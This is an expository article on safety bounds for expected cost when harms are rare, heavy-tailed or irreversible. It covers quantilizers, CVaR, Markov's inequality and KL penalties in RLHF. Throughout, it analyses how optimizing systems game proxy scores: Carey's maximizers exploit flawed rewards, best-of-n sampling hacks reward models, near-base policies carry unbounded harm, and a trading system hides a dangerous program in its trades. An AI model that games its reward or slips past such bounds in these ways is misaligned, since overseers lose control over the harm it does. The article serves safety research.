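# Safety bounds on expected cost when harms are heavy-tailed or irreversible

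## What a bound on expected cost says

An expected-cost bound guarantees that the probability-weighted average of the harm a decision-maker might do stays below some level. Researchers have proposed several ways to obtain such guarantees, both in AI safety and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The guarantees differ in how they measure harm and in what they compare it with, but each limits an average. An average can stay low even when most of the harm comes from events so rare that few records contain one.

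### Cost, policy and budget

A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each action the system might take. An episode is one run of the system from start to finish, and its *cost* is a non-negative number for the harm done, measured in money, injuries or anything else that adds up, and zero if nothing went wrong. The designer may write the cost function down, or nobody may know it, in which case the guarantee has to hold for whatever it turns out to be. The *expected cost* of a policy is the sum of all possible costs, each multiplied by its probability, and a *budget* is a number that the expected cost must not exceed.

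A budget on expected cost limits the average over episodes, not the cost of any single episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its expected cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

A bound on expected cost can take three forms. One is a multiple of a trusted policy's cost. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports Jessica Taylor's proof of such a bound for a "quantilizer", a system that picks at random from the best 10% of the actions a trusted policy might take. The quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times the trusted policy's, because no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under that policy. *How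 Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states this limit on the probabilities as a lemma.

The guarantee may instead be a preset limit on expected cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the standard version, which allows only policies whose expected cost, with later steps counting for less, stays within the limit. Alternatively, the designer may subtract some multiple of the expected cost from the system's reward. Penalties on side effects work this way, and so do penalties on divergence from a trusted policy, except that those penalize unfamiliar behaviour in the hope that it correlates with harm. A fixed multiple forbids nothing outright, since a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of harm.

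### A running example

Suppose each run of a system has a 1% chance of an ordinary fault, which costs 100, and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe, which costs 1,000,000. Otherwise, the run costs nothing. The expected cost per run is 0.01 × 100 + 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 2. The catastrophe contributes half of this, although most operators will never see one.

Suppose an engineer removes every fault but doubles the chance of catastrophe by doing so. The expected cost is 0.000002 × 1,000,000, which is 2 again. Both systems meet a bound of 2 and have the same mean, even though the second is twice as likely to end in disaster and will show no faults before then. Someone who objects to this change may think that 1,000,000 is too low a cost for the catastrophe, which a higher number would fix, or that the mean is the wrong summary, which would require a different measure.

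### Rare harm, heavy tails and infinite means

A cost is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses a formal version of this definition, in which e^(tx) × P(cost above x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Writers on catastrophic risk often use the term more loosely, for any harm that is rare and large.

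The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which

P(cost above x) = (m / x)^a for every x of at least m,

where m is the smallest possible cost and the power a is the *tail index*. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^a, and it does so at every scale, so the step from a million to two million is no harder than the step from one to two. A smaller index means a heavier tail. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, list the consequences: the mean is am/(a − 1) when a is above 1 and infinite otherwise, and the variance is infinite when a is 2 or less. Other distributions also have a tail index if P(cost above x) is proportional to x^(−a) once x is large. Not every heavy tail has one, though. *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026) gives the lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve, as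 a heavy-tailed case without a power law.

The running example is not heavy-tailed in this sense, because its cost takes only three values and never exceeds 1,000,000. Kwa and colleagues note that any distribution over finitely many values is bounded, though they would still call one "effectively" heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed model fits it well over its range. The harm in the example is *rare but bounded*. Its cost has a mean, but the practical problem is that the event responsible for half of that mean hardly ever occurs.

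A *heavy tail with a finite mean* is a different condition, because no worst case exists to plan for. Norton and colleagues use a convenient fact about the Pareto distribution: the costs that exceed any threshold average a/(a − 1) times that threshold. With a tail index of 1.5 that is three times the threshold, and with an index of 1.1 it is eleven times, whether the threshold is a thousand or a billion. The index also decides where the expected harm sits. Here are three costs that all have a mean of exactly 2, so that all three meet the same budget:

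| Cost with mean 2 | Chance of exceeding 100 | Share of the mean from costs above 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | about 2 in 10^22 | effectively none |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | about 1 in 1,800 | 0.08% |
| Pareto, index 1.1 | about 1 in 1,000 | 21% |

In the last row, about four runs in a hundred million account for a fifth of the expected harm. The running example is worse by this measure, since half of its mean comes from a single event with a cost of 1,000,000. A heavy tail is neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophes to dominate an average.

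When the tail index is 1 or less, the harm has an *infinite mean*, and no system that causes it can meet any budget. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, list many estimates in that range. The estimates are 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from both nuclear power accidents and cyber incidents, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. Those for earthquake losses run from 0.6 to 1.5, and those for deaths in pandemics and in major earthquakes are below 1. The evidence is weaker than the list suggests. For bank operational losses, six of eight business lines had an estimate below 1, but only two were below it by a statistically significant margin. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, concede that nobody can be sure any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model. The figures also describe domains in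 which autonomous systems might act, not harm done by those systems.

The world contains a finite amount of money and a finite number of people, so every real harm has a ceiling and every real mean is finite. But the mean can depend heavily on where the designer sets the ceiling. For example, a Pareto cost with index 0.7 and a minimum of 1 has a mean of about 208 if anything above a million is counted as a million, and about 1,670 if the ceiling is a billion. The designer's guess about the largest conceivable disaster therefore changes the mean about eightfold, and ordinary data provide almost no evidence about that guess. Chen and colleagues similarly complain that the result of cutting off a tail varies greatly with the method.

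### Harm that cannot be undone

Harms differ in permanence as well as in size and probability. A harm is *irreversible* if nobody can restore the earlier range of options, and it is usually modelled as a state that the system can enter but not leave. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tests simulated robots on such hazards, including objects that fall out of reach, motors that burn out and cloth that tears. To isolate the effect of permanence, it compares two versions of a task in which a robot arm moves objects near the edge of a table. In the first version, objects that fall cannot be recovered, while in the second, a shelf within the arm's reach catches them. Objects leave the table equally often in both. With the targets closest to the edge, 95% of runs in the first version ended in the irreversible state, compared with none in the version with the shelf.

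Whether a change is irreversible depends on who is trying to reverse it. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of a broken glass and an agent with only some glue. It also points out that some irreversible changes are welcome, such as stirring cream into coffee, so the definition must require harm as well as a trap. Irreversible harm is awkward for theory because most learning algorithms assume that later good performance can make up for early mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the counterexample of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. It also describes an agent with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside help or prior knowledge, the agent can find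 out which is which only by risking the bad one.

An expected-cost bound needs a number for irreversible harm, and that number depends partly on accounting choices. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) represents irreparable damage as a single loss that can be arbitrarily large, so the size of the loss stands in for its permanence. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) instead gives the agent a fixed bad reward at every step it spends in an irreversible state. The total then depends on how many steps the designer counts and how much later steps are discounted. A penalty of 1 per step adds up to 1,000 over 1,000 steps, but only to 100 over infinitely many steps if each counts 1% less than the one before. The mean in the running example is 2 whether the 1,000,000 represents a very expensive accident that insurance covers or the value somebody assigned to a permanent loss.

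### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Two measures from finance describe the bad end of the distribution directly. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the smallest cost that the system exceeds with probability at most α. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Unlike VaR, which only marks where the bad outcomes begin, CVaR also depends on how bad they are.

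The fraction α is the *tail mass*, so α = 0.1 below always means the worst 10%. Tetteh and Fleming use the same convention, but Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, label the measure by the probability of the outcomes left out, so their 0.90 is a tail mass of 0.1. In the running example, CVaR at a tail mass of 0.1 is 20, but a reader who mistook 0.1 for the fraction left out would average over the worst 90% and get 2.2.

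The CVaR is 20 because only about 1% of runs do any harm. The worst 10% therefore contains all the harmful runs plus some harmless ones, and the whole expected cost of 2 is spread over a tenth of the runs. The edge of the worst 10% falls inside a block of runs with equal cost, and *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) gives the weighted average that handles such cases. VaR at the same tail mass is 0, because 99% of runs cost nothing. The system without faults also has a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 20, so moving from the mean to a tail measure does not by itself distinguish the two systems.

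### What a low mean rules out

A bound on the mean is still worth something. If the expected cost is at most b, then for any positive x

P(cost of at least x) ≤ b / x.

This is Markov's inequality, and the argument for it takes one line. Runs that cost at least x contribute at least x × P(cost of at least x) to the mean, the other runs contribute nothing negative, and the total is at most b. The only assumption is that cost is never below zero, so the inequality holds for heavy tails as well as for light ones, provided the bound on the mean is true. For a budget of 2 it gives these ceilings, in runs per million:

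| Cost of at least | Markov's ceiling | Running example | No faults, double the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 10,001 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The system without faults reaches the ceiling set by Markov's inequality exactly at a cost of 1,000,000. The mean alone cannot give a tighter bound, because for any cost level above the budget, some system with the permitted mean reaches the ceiling. The ceiling also falls slowly, in inverse proportion to the cost, so a harm a thousand times larger need only be a thousand times rarer.

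A budget on expected cost also limits the probability of a catastrophe. If the cost function assigns a catastrophe a cost of K, a budget of b limits its probability in any one run to b/K, though that probability accumulates over many runs. With K at 1,000,000 and a budget of 2, the limit is two in a million. If the designer underrates the same catastrophe and assigns it a cost of 10,000, the same budget allows a probability of up to one in 5,000 per run.

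## Sampling from the best fraction of trusted actions (quantilizers)

Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a substitute for a system that always takes the highest-scoring action. Such a maximizer does badly when its score leaves out something people care about. MIRI gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer also favors high-scoring actions, but it can depart only by a fixed amount from a trusted distribution over actions, called the base distribution.

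### The rule

The designer supplies a base distribution p (for instance, the probability that a person would take each action), a score for every action and a fraction q. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and goes down the ranking until the actions it has passed have a total probability of q under p. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities:

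P(a) = p(a)/q for actions above the cut-off, and 0 for actions below it.

An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. Suppose q is 0.01, and people take the best action 0.5% of the time and the second-best 2% of the time. The quantilizer then takes the best action with probability 0.005/0.01, or 50%, and the second-best with the other 50%. It matches the base distribution when q = 1 and becomes a maximizer as q approaches 0, though only over actions that the base distribution could produce.

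### Why the bound holds

Write c(a) for the expected cost of action a. Taylor requires of a policy P that

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a)

for every non-negative function c. The designer doesn't have to know which of these functions is the real one, because the inequality covers them all.

This requirement implies a *density-ratio cap*, P(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action. Suppose a policy broke the cap at some action a*, and let the cost be 1/p(a*) at a* and zero everywhere else. The expected cost is p(a*) × 1/p(a*) = 1 under the base distribution and P(a*)/p(a*) under the policy. The latter is more than 1/q, so the policy violates the requirement. If the base distribution never produces a*, a cost placed only there has an expected value of zero under the base distribution and a positive one under the policy, which also violates the requirement. Conversely, multiplying both sides of the cap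 by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the requirement.

The remaining step is to find the policy with the highest expected score under the cap. The policy can give each action a probability of at most p(a)/q, and its probabilities must sum to 1. If a better action is below its cap while a worse one has positive probability, moving probability from the worse action to the better one raises the expected score. The best policy therefore gives the highest-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the total reaches 1, which happens when these actions have a total base probability of q. This policy is the quantilizer, so no other policy gets a higher expected score while keeping the expected cost within 1/q times the base expected cost for every possible cost function.

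Because the function c depends only on the action, the bound assumes that an action does the same expected harm whoever takes it. But an order to sell shares may be harmless when one trader places it and ruinous when ten thousand copies of a system place it in the same second.

### What it guarantees about a catastrophe

Since c can be any non-negative function, it can be the probability that an action leads to a catastrophe. By the same inequality, a catastrophe is then at most 1/q times as likely under a quantilizer as under the base distribution.

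Suppose the costs in the running example come from trusted human operators, and a designer builds a quantilizer on their behaviour with q = 0.01. The expected cost per run may rise from 2 to as much as 200, and the probability of catastrophe from one in a million to as high as one in ten thousand. This guarantee is stronger than an expected-cost budget of 200 alone, which by Markov's inequality would allow a cost of 1,000,000 with a probability of up to two in ten thousand.

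The quantilizer can come very close to these limits, so the factor of 100 is not just an artefact of the proof. If the catastrophic actions score highest and the faulty ones come next, the quantilizer causes a catastrophe with probability 0.0001 and an ordinary fault in all remaining runs. The expected cost is then 100 + 99.99 = 199.99, which is also the CVaR of the operators' cost at a tail mass of 0.01. The factor of 100 applies to each run separately, as does the limit that a budget sets.

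### When nobody knows the base cost

The bound is a multiple of the base cost, which the designer has to estimate. Suppose the operators have a record of 10,000 runs. The chance that it contains a catastrophe is about 1%, so the average cost on record is probably close to 1, all of it from faults. A designer who accepts an expected cost of 50 divides 1 by 50 and sets q at 0.02. The true base cost is 2 once catastrophes are included, so the true ceiling is 100. If the unseen catastrophe had cost a billion, the base cost would have been 1,001 and the ceiling 50,050, with the same record. Taylor's theorem holds in both cases. The error comes from using the record to estimate the base cost, a step the theorem doesn't cover.

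If the base cost has an infinite mean, both sides of the inequality can be infinite, and the bound then places no limit on expected cost. The chance of exceeding any given cost still rises by a factor of at most 1/q, but heavier tails allow larger increases in cost. With a Pareto tail of index a, multiplying the probabilities by 1/q multiplies the cost at any fixed probability by (1/q)^(1/a). For q = 0.01 and an index of 1.5, the cost exceeded in one run in a million can become about 22 times larger. With an index of 0.7, which is near the estimates for cyber incidents and nuclear accidents, it can become about 720 times larger.

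### Harms that benefits used to balance

Ordinary actions may have large effects, both good and bad. Suppose that half of the things a person might do on a given morning eventually do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm, in ways nobody can foresee. The average effect is zero, but the expected cost is 500 because cost counts harm and ignores benefits. For q = 0.01, the bound is 500/0.01 = 50,000, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible harm. The top 1% of actions might all be harmful, in which case the quantilizer does 1,000 units of harm every time, even though the actions of the person it imitates have an average effect of zero.

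This happens only if the score is correlated with the hidden harm. If the two are unrelated, the effects cancel for the quantilizer as well. But the bound was appealing because it required no such assumption. MIRI lists this among the method's known weaknesses, noting that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when the actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

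Carey works out when a guarantee exists at all. In this framework the true performance of an action is its score plus a hidden part, which may be positive or negative. The demonstrations in the base distribution are "k-adequate" if the hidden part averages at least −k over them, so that the teachers do not themselves make serious mistakes that the score omits. The strategy with the best worst-case performance then depends on the range of the hidden part:

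| Hidden part of the reward | Best strategy in the worst case | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| At most c | Quantilizer | Its expected score, minus (k + (1 − q)c)/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Maximizer or imitator, whichever does better | Highest score minus c, or the demonstrators' average score minus k |
| No limit in either direction | Exact imitation | The demonstrators' average score minus k |

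Taylor's setting is the first row with c = 0, where hidden effects can only be bad. The guarantee depends heavily on that assumption. With k = 2 and q = 0.01, the quantilizer loses at most 200 to hidden effects if c is 0, but it can lose 99,200 if actions can have hidden benefits of up to 1,000. The demonstrations still average −2 in the second case, because benefits of 1,000 on 99% of the actions can offset nearly all of a harm of 99,200 on the remaining 1%.

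In the last row, even a small departure from imitation removes the guarantee, because it makes one action more likely and another less likely. An adversary can assign an enormous harm to the first and an offsetting benefit to the second, which leaves the demonstrators' average unchanged but makes the new policy arbitrarily bad. The second row is less relevant to catastrophes because it assumes a known limit on the harm.

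The designer can classify the morning's choices in two ways, and the possible loss is large in both. If only harms count, k is 500, c is 0, and the possible loss is 50,000. If benefits offset harms, k is 0, c is 1,000, and the possible loss is 99,000. A quantilizer suits tasks in which the trusted actions do little harm, but not tasks in which they do great harm and equally great good.

### Three experiments

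Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a score that diverges from the true goal. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the score rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a robot has to stay up and move forward, but the score is how far it leans. Video Pinball uses the game's own score, but the designer doesn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Human players supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded games respectively. Carey compared networks trained to imitate the best fraction of these recordings with a network trained on all of them and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the score.

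The maximizers gamed the score in all three tasks. The car parked on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true goal in every task. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat the plain imitator, while those with larger fractions barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the detailed results fully support this only for the comparison with the maximizers.

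The pattern is nearly the opposite of what the theorems would suggest. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks with a guarantee, because its hidden part is a penalty that never exceeds zero. Carey points out that the theorems describe an exact quantilizer, whereas the networks only approximate one and learn from samples of the base distribution. The samples are also small, since the best 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, compared with 38 in Hopper. None of the tasks contains a rare catastrophe, so the experiments provide evidence about gamed scores but don't test the bound on rare harm.

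### Repeated decisions

The proof covers a single choice. Suppose a system plays two games. In each, it picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. The base distribution is uniform, and q = 1/8. If the system quantilizes each game separately, it picks both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. If it quantilizes the pair as one decision, it picks from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5.

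Suppose that harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. The base distribution produces such a pair one time in 64. The separate quantilizers always produce one, so their expected cost is 64 times the base cost. The joint quantilizer produces one only one time in eight, so its expected cost is eight times the base cost, the most the theorem allows. The separate quantilizers score higher, with an average total of 1.875 against 1.67, but they do so by exceeding that limit on expected cost.

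With n separate decisions, the factor is (1/q)^n, which is a million for q = 0.01 and n = 3. If a catastrophe requires three successive actions, each of which people choose 1% of the time, its base probability is one in a million, but a system that quantilizes each step with q = 0.01 could cause it with certainty.

If the cost of a set of actions is the sum of their individual costs, quantilizing each decision separately keeps the total expected cost within 1/q times the base total, however many decisions there are. But harm often depends on the combination of actions, and then this bound can fail. In Taylor's example, a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, with a base distribution of 50% for each. Unknown to the designer, another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. A system that trades so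 as to spell out a dangerous program makes each trade only twice as likely as it was, but makes the whole sequence 2^1,000,000 times as likely. Assuming additive costs would miss this and put the expected harm at no more than double the base level.

Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but makes the system less useful. A fraction of 0.01 then applies once to the system's entire course of action, which is therefore only as unusual as the best of about a hundred human attempts.

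Vanessa Kosoy's "quantilal" policies offer a middle way for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state and action. Kosoy assumes that each state has an unknown penalty and that the cost is the sum of the penalties along the way, with later ones discounted. The relevant ratio is then the share of discounted time the agent spends in a state divided by the share the base policy spends there. The quantilal policy maximizes expected reward minus a constant times the largest such ratio over all states. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* shows how to find it by linear programming. The unknowns are the shares of discounted time for each combination of state and action. The constraints require the shares to add up to 1, be consistent with the transition probabilities and equal zero wherever the base policy never goes.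 Computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

This answers the objection about repeated games if the state records everything the harm depends on. For the trading system, the state would have to include the other computer's file, which has 2^1,000,000 possible versions, and the designer would have to know that the file exists. The method also requires knowing the transition probabilities in advance.

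Discounting creates a further gap when one of the states is a trap. An agent that enters a trap at step N and never leaves spends a share λ^N of its discounted time there, where λ is the discount factor. With λ = 0.99, an agent that is certain to fall in at step 917 spends less than one ten-thousandth of its discounted time in the trap, so a limit of one in ten thousand on that share would not by itself prevent this.

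*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) defines a sequential quantilizer for environments assumed to have no traps. The agent moves at random until it has visited every state, then picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. If the observed reward is false in k of n states, the average shortfall from the best possible reward is at most 1 − (1 − √(k/n))², which is 0.19 for one false state in a hundred. The method is of no use where entering some state is irreversible, because the agent must visit every state before it chooses.

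### Choosing q

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a formula for q: divide the expected error under the trusted distribution by the risk that the designer will accept. With a base cost of 2 and an acceptable cost of 50, q is 0.04. A designer who also wants the probability of catastrophe to stay below one in 100,000 needs a q of at least 0.1, and the larger value has to win. These are the limits for the running example:

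| q | Bound on expected cost | Worst case that can occur | Catastrophe at most once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1,000,000 runs |
| 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 100,000 runs |
| 0.01 | 200 | 199.99 | 10,000 runs |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 1,099.90 | 1,000 runs |

If q is too large, it lets in many mediocre actions, and the designer will notice that the system performs hardly better than the people it imitates. A q that is too small is harder to notice because, if the very best scores belong to harmful actions, lowering q improves the score at every step while harmful actions take up more and more of the selected fraction. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance until a "possibly sudden" failure. Testing offers limited protection, since at q = 0.01 a trial of 1,000 runs would miss the catastrophe in the worst case about 90% of the time.

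Sometimes no value of q works because every high-scoring action is harmful. In that case the score is wrong, and the designer has to replace it.

Another possible rule selects actions whose score is within, say, 5% of the maximum. This excludes mediocre actions, but it removes the cap on how much more likely any action can become. The actions near the maximum might have a total base probability of one in a billion, in which case each would become a billion times more likely. A better remedy is to change the task so that many safe plans score highly, for example by giving the system simple tools and limiting the score to what those tools can achieve. The top fraction then contains mostly safe plans.

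Developers of language models already use a method closely related to the quantilizer. In best-of-n sampling, a model generates n responses and returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) rescales the scores so that they are uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model. The winning score u then has density n·u^(n−1), which never exceeds n. Best-of-n therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but its average score is lower. For n = 100, the average rescaled score is 0.990, compared with 0.995 for the quantilizer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that every response still comes from the base model, so the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its base probability and the number of draws. It also shows that the KL divergence, a measure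 of average departure from the base model, is at most log n.

Research on choosing n is therefore relevant to choosing q. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can do as well as any method if the base model covers good responses thoroughly and n is well chosen, but that it gets worse once n passes a critical value. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose with n and then fell, while the score kept rising. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under common conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, and their HedgeTune algorithm locates it from a sample of responses with both scores and true rewards. This is useful for everyday quality, but for rare harm it has the same problem as the 10,000 runs, because a catastrophe absent from the sample has no effect on the chosen n. The theorem also assumes that the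 true reward is bounded, which excludes unbounded heavy tails.

### Choosing the base distribution

The base distribution has to be safe to sample from, and nobody knows how to write down such a distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a model trained on what people do or write, prompted for the plan of a good and capable person. The model may instead imitate someone who only believes himself to be good. As q shrinks, the samples come from less and less typical authors, who may be more capable than anyone alive or may not resemble humans at all. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model by about as much as it is more powerful. A reply argues that quantilizers should instead be compared with systems that search for high scores without any base distribution, and that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger worry than filtering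 for high scores.

Prompting a language model also weakens the guarantee. Conditioning on a prompt of probability q can make a continuation up to 1/q times likelier than it was in human text overall, just as selecting the top fraction q does. Carey, writing as RyanCarey (2021) in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, concludes that a prompted language model is a quantilizer with a very low q, and so has a weak guarantee. If a prompt would appear in one in a billion human texts, it can make a continuation up to a billion times likelier, even before any further selection.

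A base distribution of human actions also includes building other machines. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid handing its task to a maximizer if such delegation would be bizarre under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* counters that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method in the systems it builds. The protection therefore depends on how rare such delegation is. If engineers hand a task to an automated optimizer in one case in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do so in one in ten, and the bound does not limit how often the optimizer then chooses a harmful action.

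## Penalising divergence from a trusted policy

Developers of language models commonly keep a system near a trusted policy with a penalty instead of a cap. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then trains to score highly on it. The reward model makes mistakes, and long training favours whatever exploits them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard correction:

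training reward = score − β × KL(new policy ‖ base policy).

The base policy is the model before this stage, and β is a positive number the designer chooses. The penalty is meant to prevent over-optimization, in which the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, sometimes to the point of nonsense.

### An average of logarithms

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy P from a base policy Q is

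KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × log(P(a)/Q(a)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if P sometimes takes an action that Q never takes.

A quantilizer limits the largest ratio P(a)/Q(a) between the new policy P and the trusted policy Q, whereas a KL budget limits only the average logarithm of that ratio, weighted by how often P takes each action. Capping the ratio at 100 keeps the KL divergence within log 100, or about 4.6 nats. A KL budget doesn't cap the ratio, because an action can be vastly more likely under P than under Q and still be too rare to raise the average much.

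Suppose a new policy raises the chance of catastrophe in the running example from one in a million to one in 10,000 and scales everything else down in proportion. The catastrophic runs contribute 0.0001 × log 100 = 0.00046 to the sum, and the others contribute about −0.0001. The policy is therefore only 0.00036 nats from the base, but its expected catastrophic cost has risen from 1 to 100. These are the worst cases that various budgets allow:

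| KL budget in nats | Highest chance of catastrophe | Expected catastrophic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 0.00036 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 640 | 1,570 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 11,900 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 76% | 763,000 |

### Which costs a KL budget controls

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) applies to KL-penalized training, shows what a budget can guarantee. For a cost C and any positive t, it gives

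expected cost under P ≤ [KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q(e^(tC))] / t.

The term E_Q(e^(tC)), called an *exponential moment*, is the average of e^(tC) under the base policy. The designer can pick whichever t gives the lowest bound. For the running example and a budget of 0.00036 nats, the best t is about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ and the bound is 101. The policy above has an expected cost of almost exactly 101, with 100 from catastrophes and 1 from faults, so the bound is nearly tight.

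But the bound requires the exponential moment, which depends on how large and how likely the catastrophe is. A designer whose 10,000 recorded runs include faults but no catastrophe would calculate a ceiling of about 1.28 from the same formula.

If the cost has light tails, a cruder summary of its distribution is enough. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the average reward can rise by at most σ√(2·KL) if the reward is *sub-Gaussian* under the base policy, meaning roughly that its tails fall at least as fast as those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The same bound applies to a cost, and any cost between 0 and K meets the condition with σ = K/2. A designer who knows only that no run can cost more than 1,000,000 therefore gets a weak guarantee. A KL budget of 0.00036 nats allows the average cost to rise by up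 to about 13,400, and guaranteeing a rise of at most 100 requires a budget of 0.00000002 nats.

The bound is vacuous when the cost is heavy-tailed. The exponential moment is at least e^(tx) × P(cost above x) for every x, and a heavy tail makes that product unbounded. The moment is therefore infinite, and so is the right-hand side of the inequality.

### The theorems on heavy-tailed reward

Kwa and colleagues prove that this failure is real and not a weakness of one inequality. They show in their first theorem that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any positive ε, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the first below ε.

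Suppose a new policy raises the trusted policy's total probability of costs above a threshold t to c/t, keeping the relative probabilities of those costs the same. These costs then contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the mean. The new policy's divergence from the trusted one is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability of these costs rose. Under a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases, while the contribution to the mean stays at c or more.

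Consider the Pareto cost with index 1.5 and mean 2, and let c be 100. Raising the chance of a cost above a million to one in 10,000 brings the expected cost to about 302 and requires a divergence of 0.0011 nats. Raising the chance of a cost above a billion to one in ten million also brings the expected cost to about 302, but requires only 0.0000015 nats. For an exponential cost with the same mean, the divergence approaches 50 nats as the threshold increases. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise the expected Pareto cost to at most 43.

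The second theorem shows that when tails are light, a finite KL budget keeps the mean finite, and the mean approaches its base value as the budget goes to zero. The third theorem extends the first to language models, using two properties: a model generates text by appending one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

Kwa and colleagues apply these results to reward, not to harm. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward model's error. If X is heavy-tailed and V is light-tailed, some policies arbitrarily close to the base policy have unlimited scores but no more utility than the base. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means a complete loss of benefit, and such a policy need not be more harmful than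 the base.

An error in the score reflects a harm when the score leaves that harm out. If a trading system's score counts its profit but not the losses it causes to others, the error is the size of those losses. Other errors, such as overrating a poem, harm nobody. The first theorem holds for any heavy-tailed quantity, so it also applies directly to a heavy-tailed harm. In that case, there are policies that barely diverge from the base but have unlimited expected harm. Whether training finds one depends on whether the score favours it.

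The theorems show that bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues are cautious in estimating how likely they are. Under a fixed penalty, they expect score and divergence to grow together, which may leave room for real improvement. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget, or a penalty that trainers keep adjusting to hit a target. Once the score is large, making rare exploits more extreme raises it more than improving ordinary responses does, so they think utility probably ends up near its base level.

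### Independence

The fourth theorem is encouraging: if the utility V and the error X are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected utility grows without limit as β goes to zero. But this requires the error to be independent of the utility, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice.

Selecting for high scores can fail to raise average utility even when the error averages zero at every level of utility. In the paper's counterexample, utility V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error X follows a wider normal distribution when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for them leaves average utility at zero. A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the paper, concluded that without independence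 between error and utility "we can predict effectively nothing".

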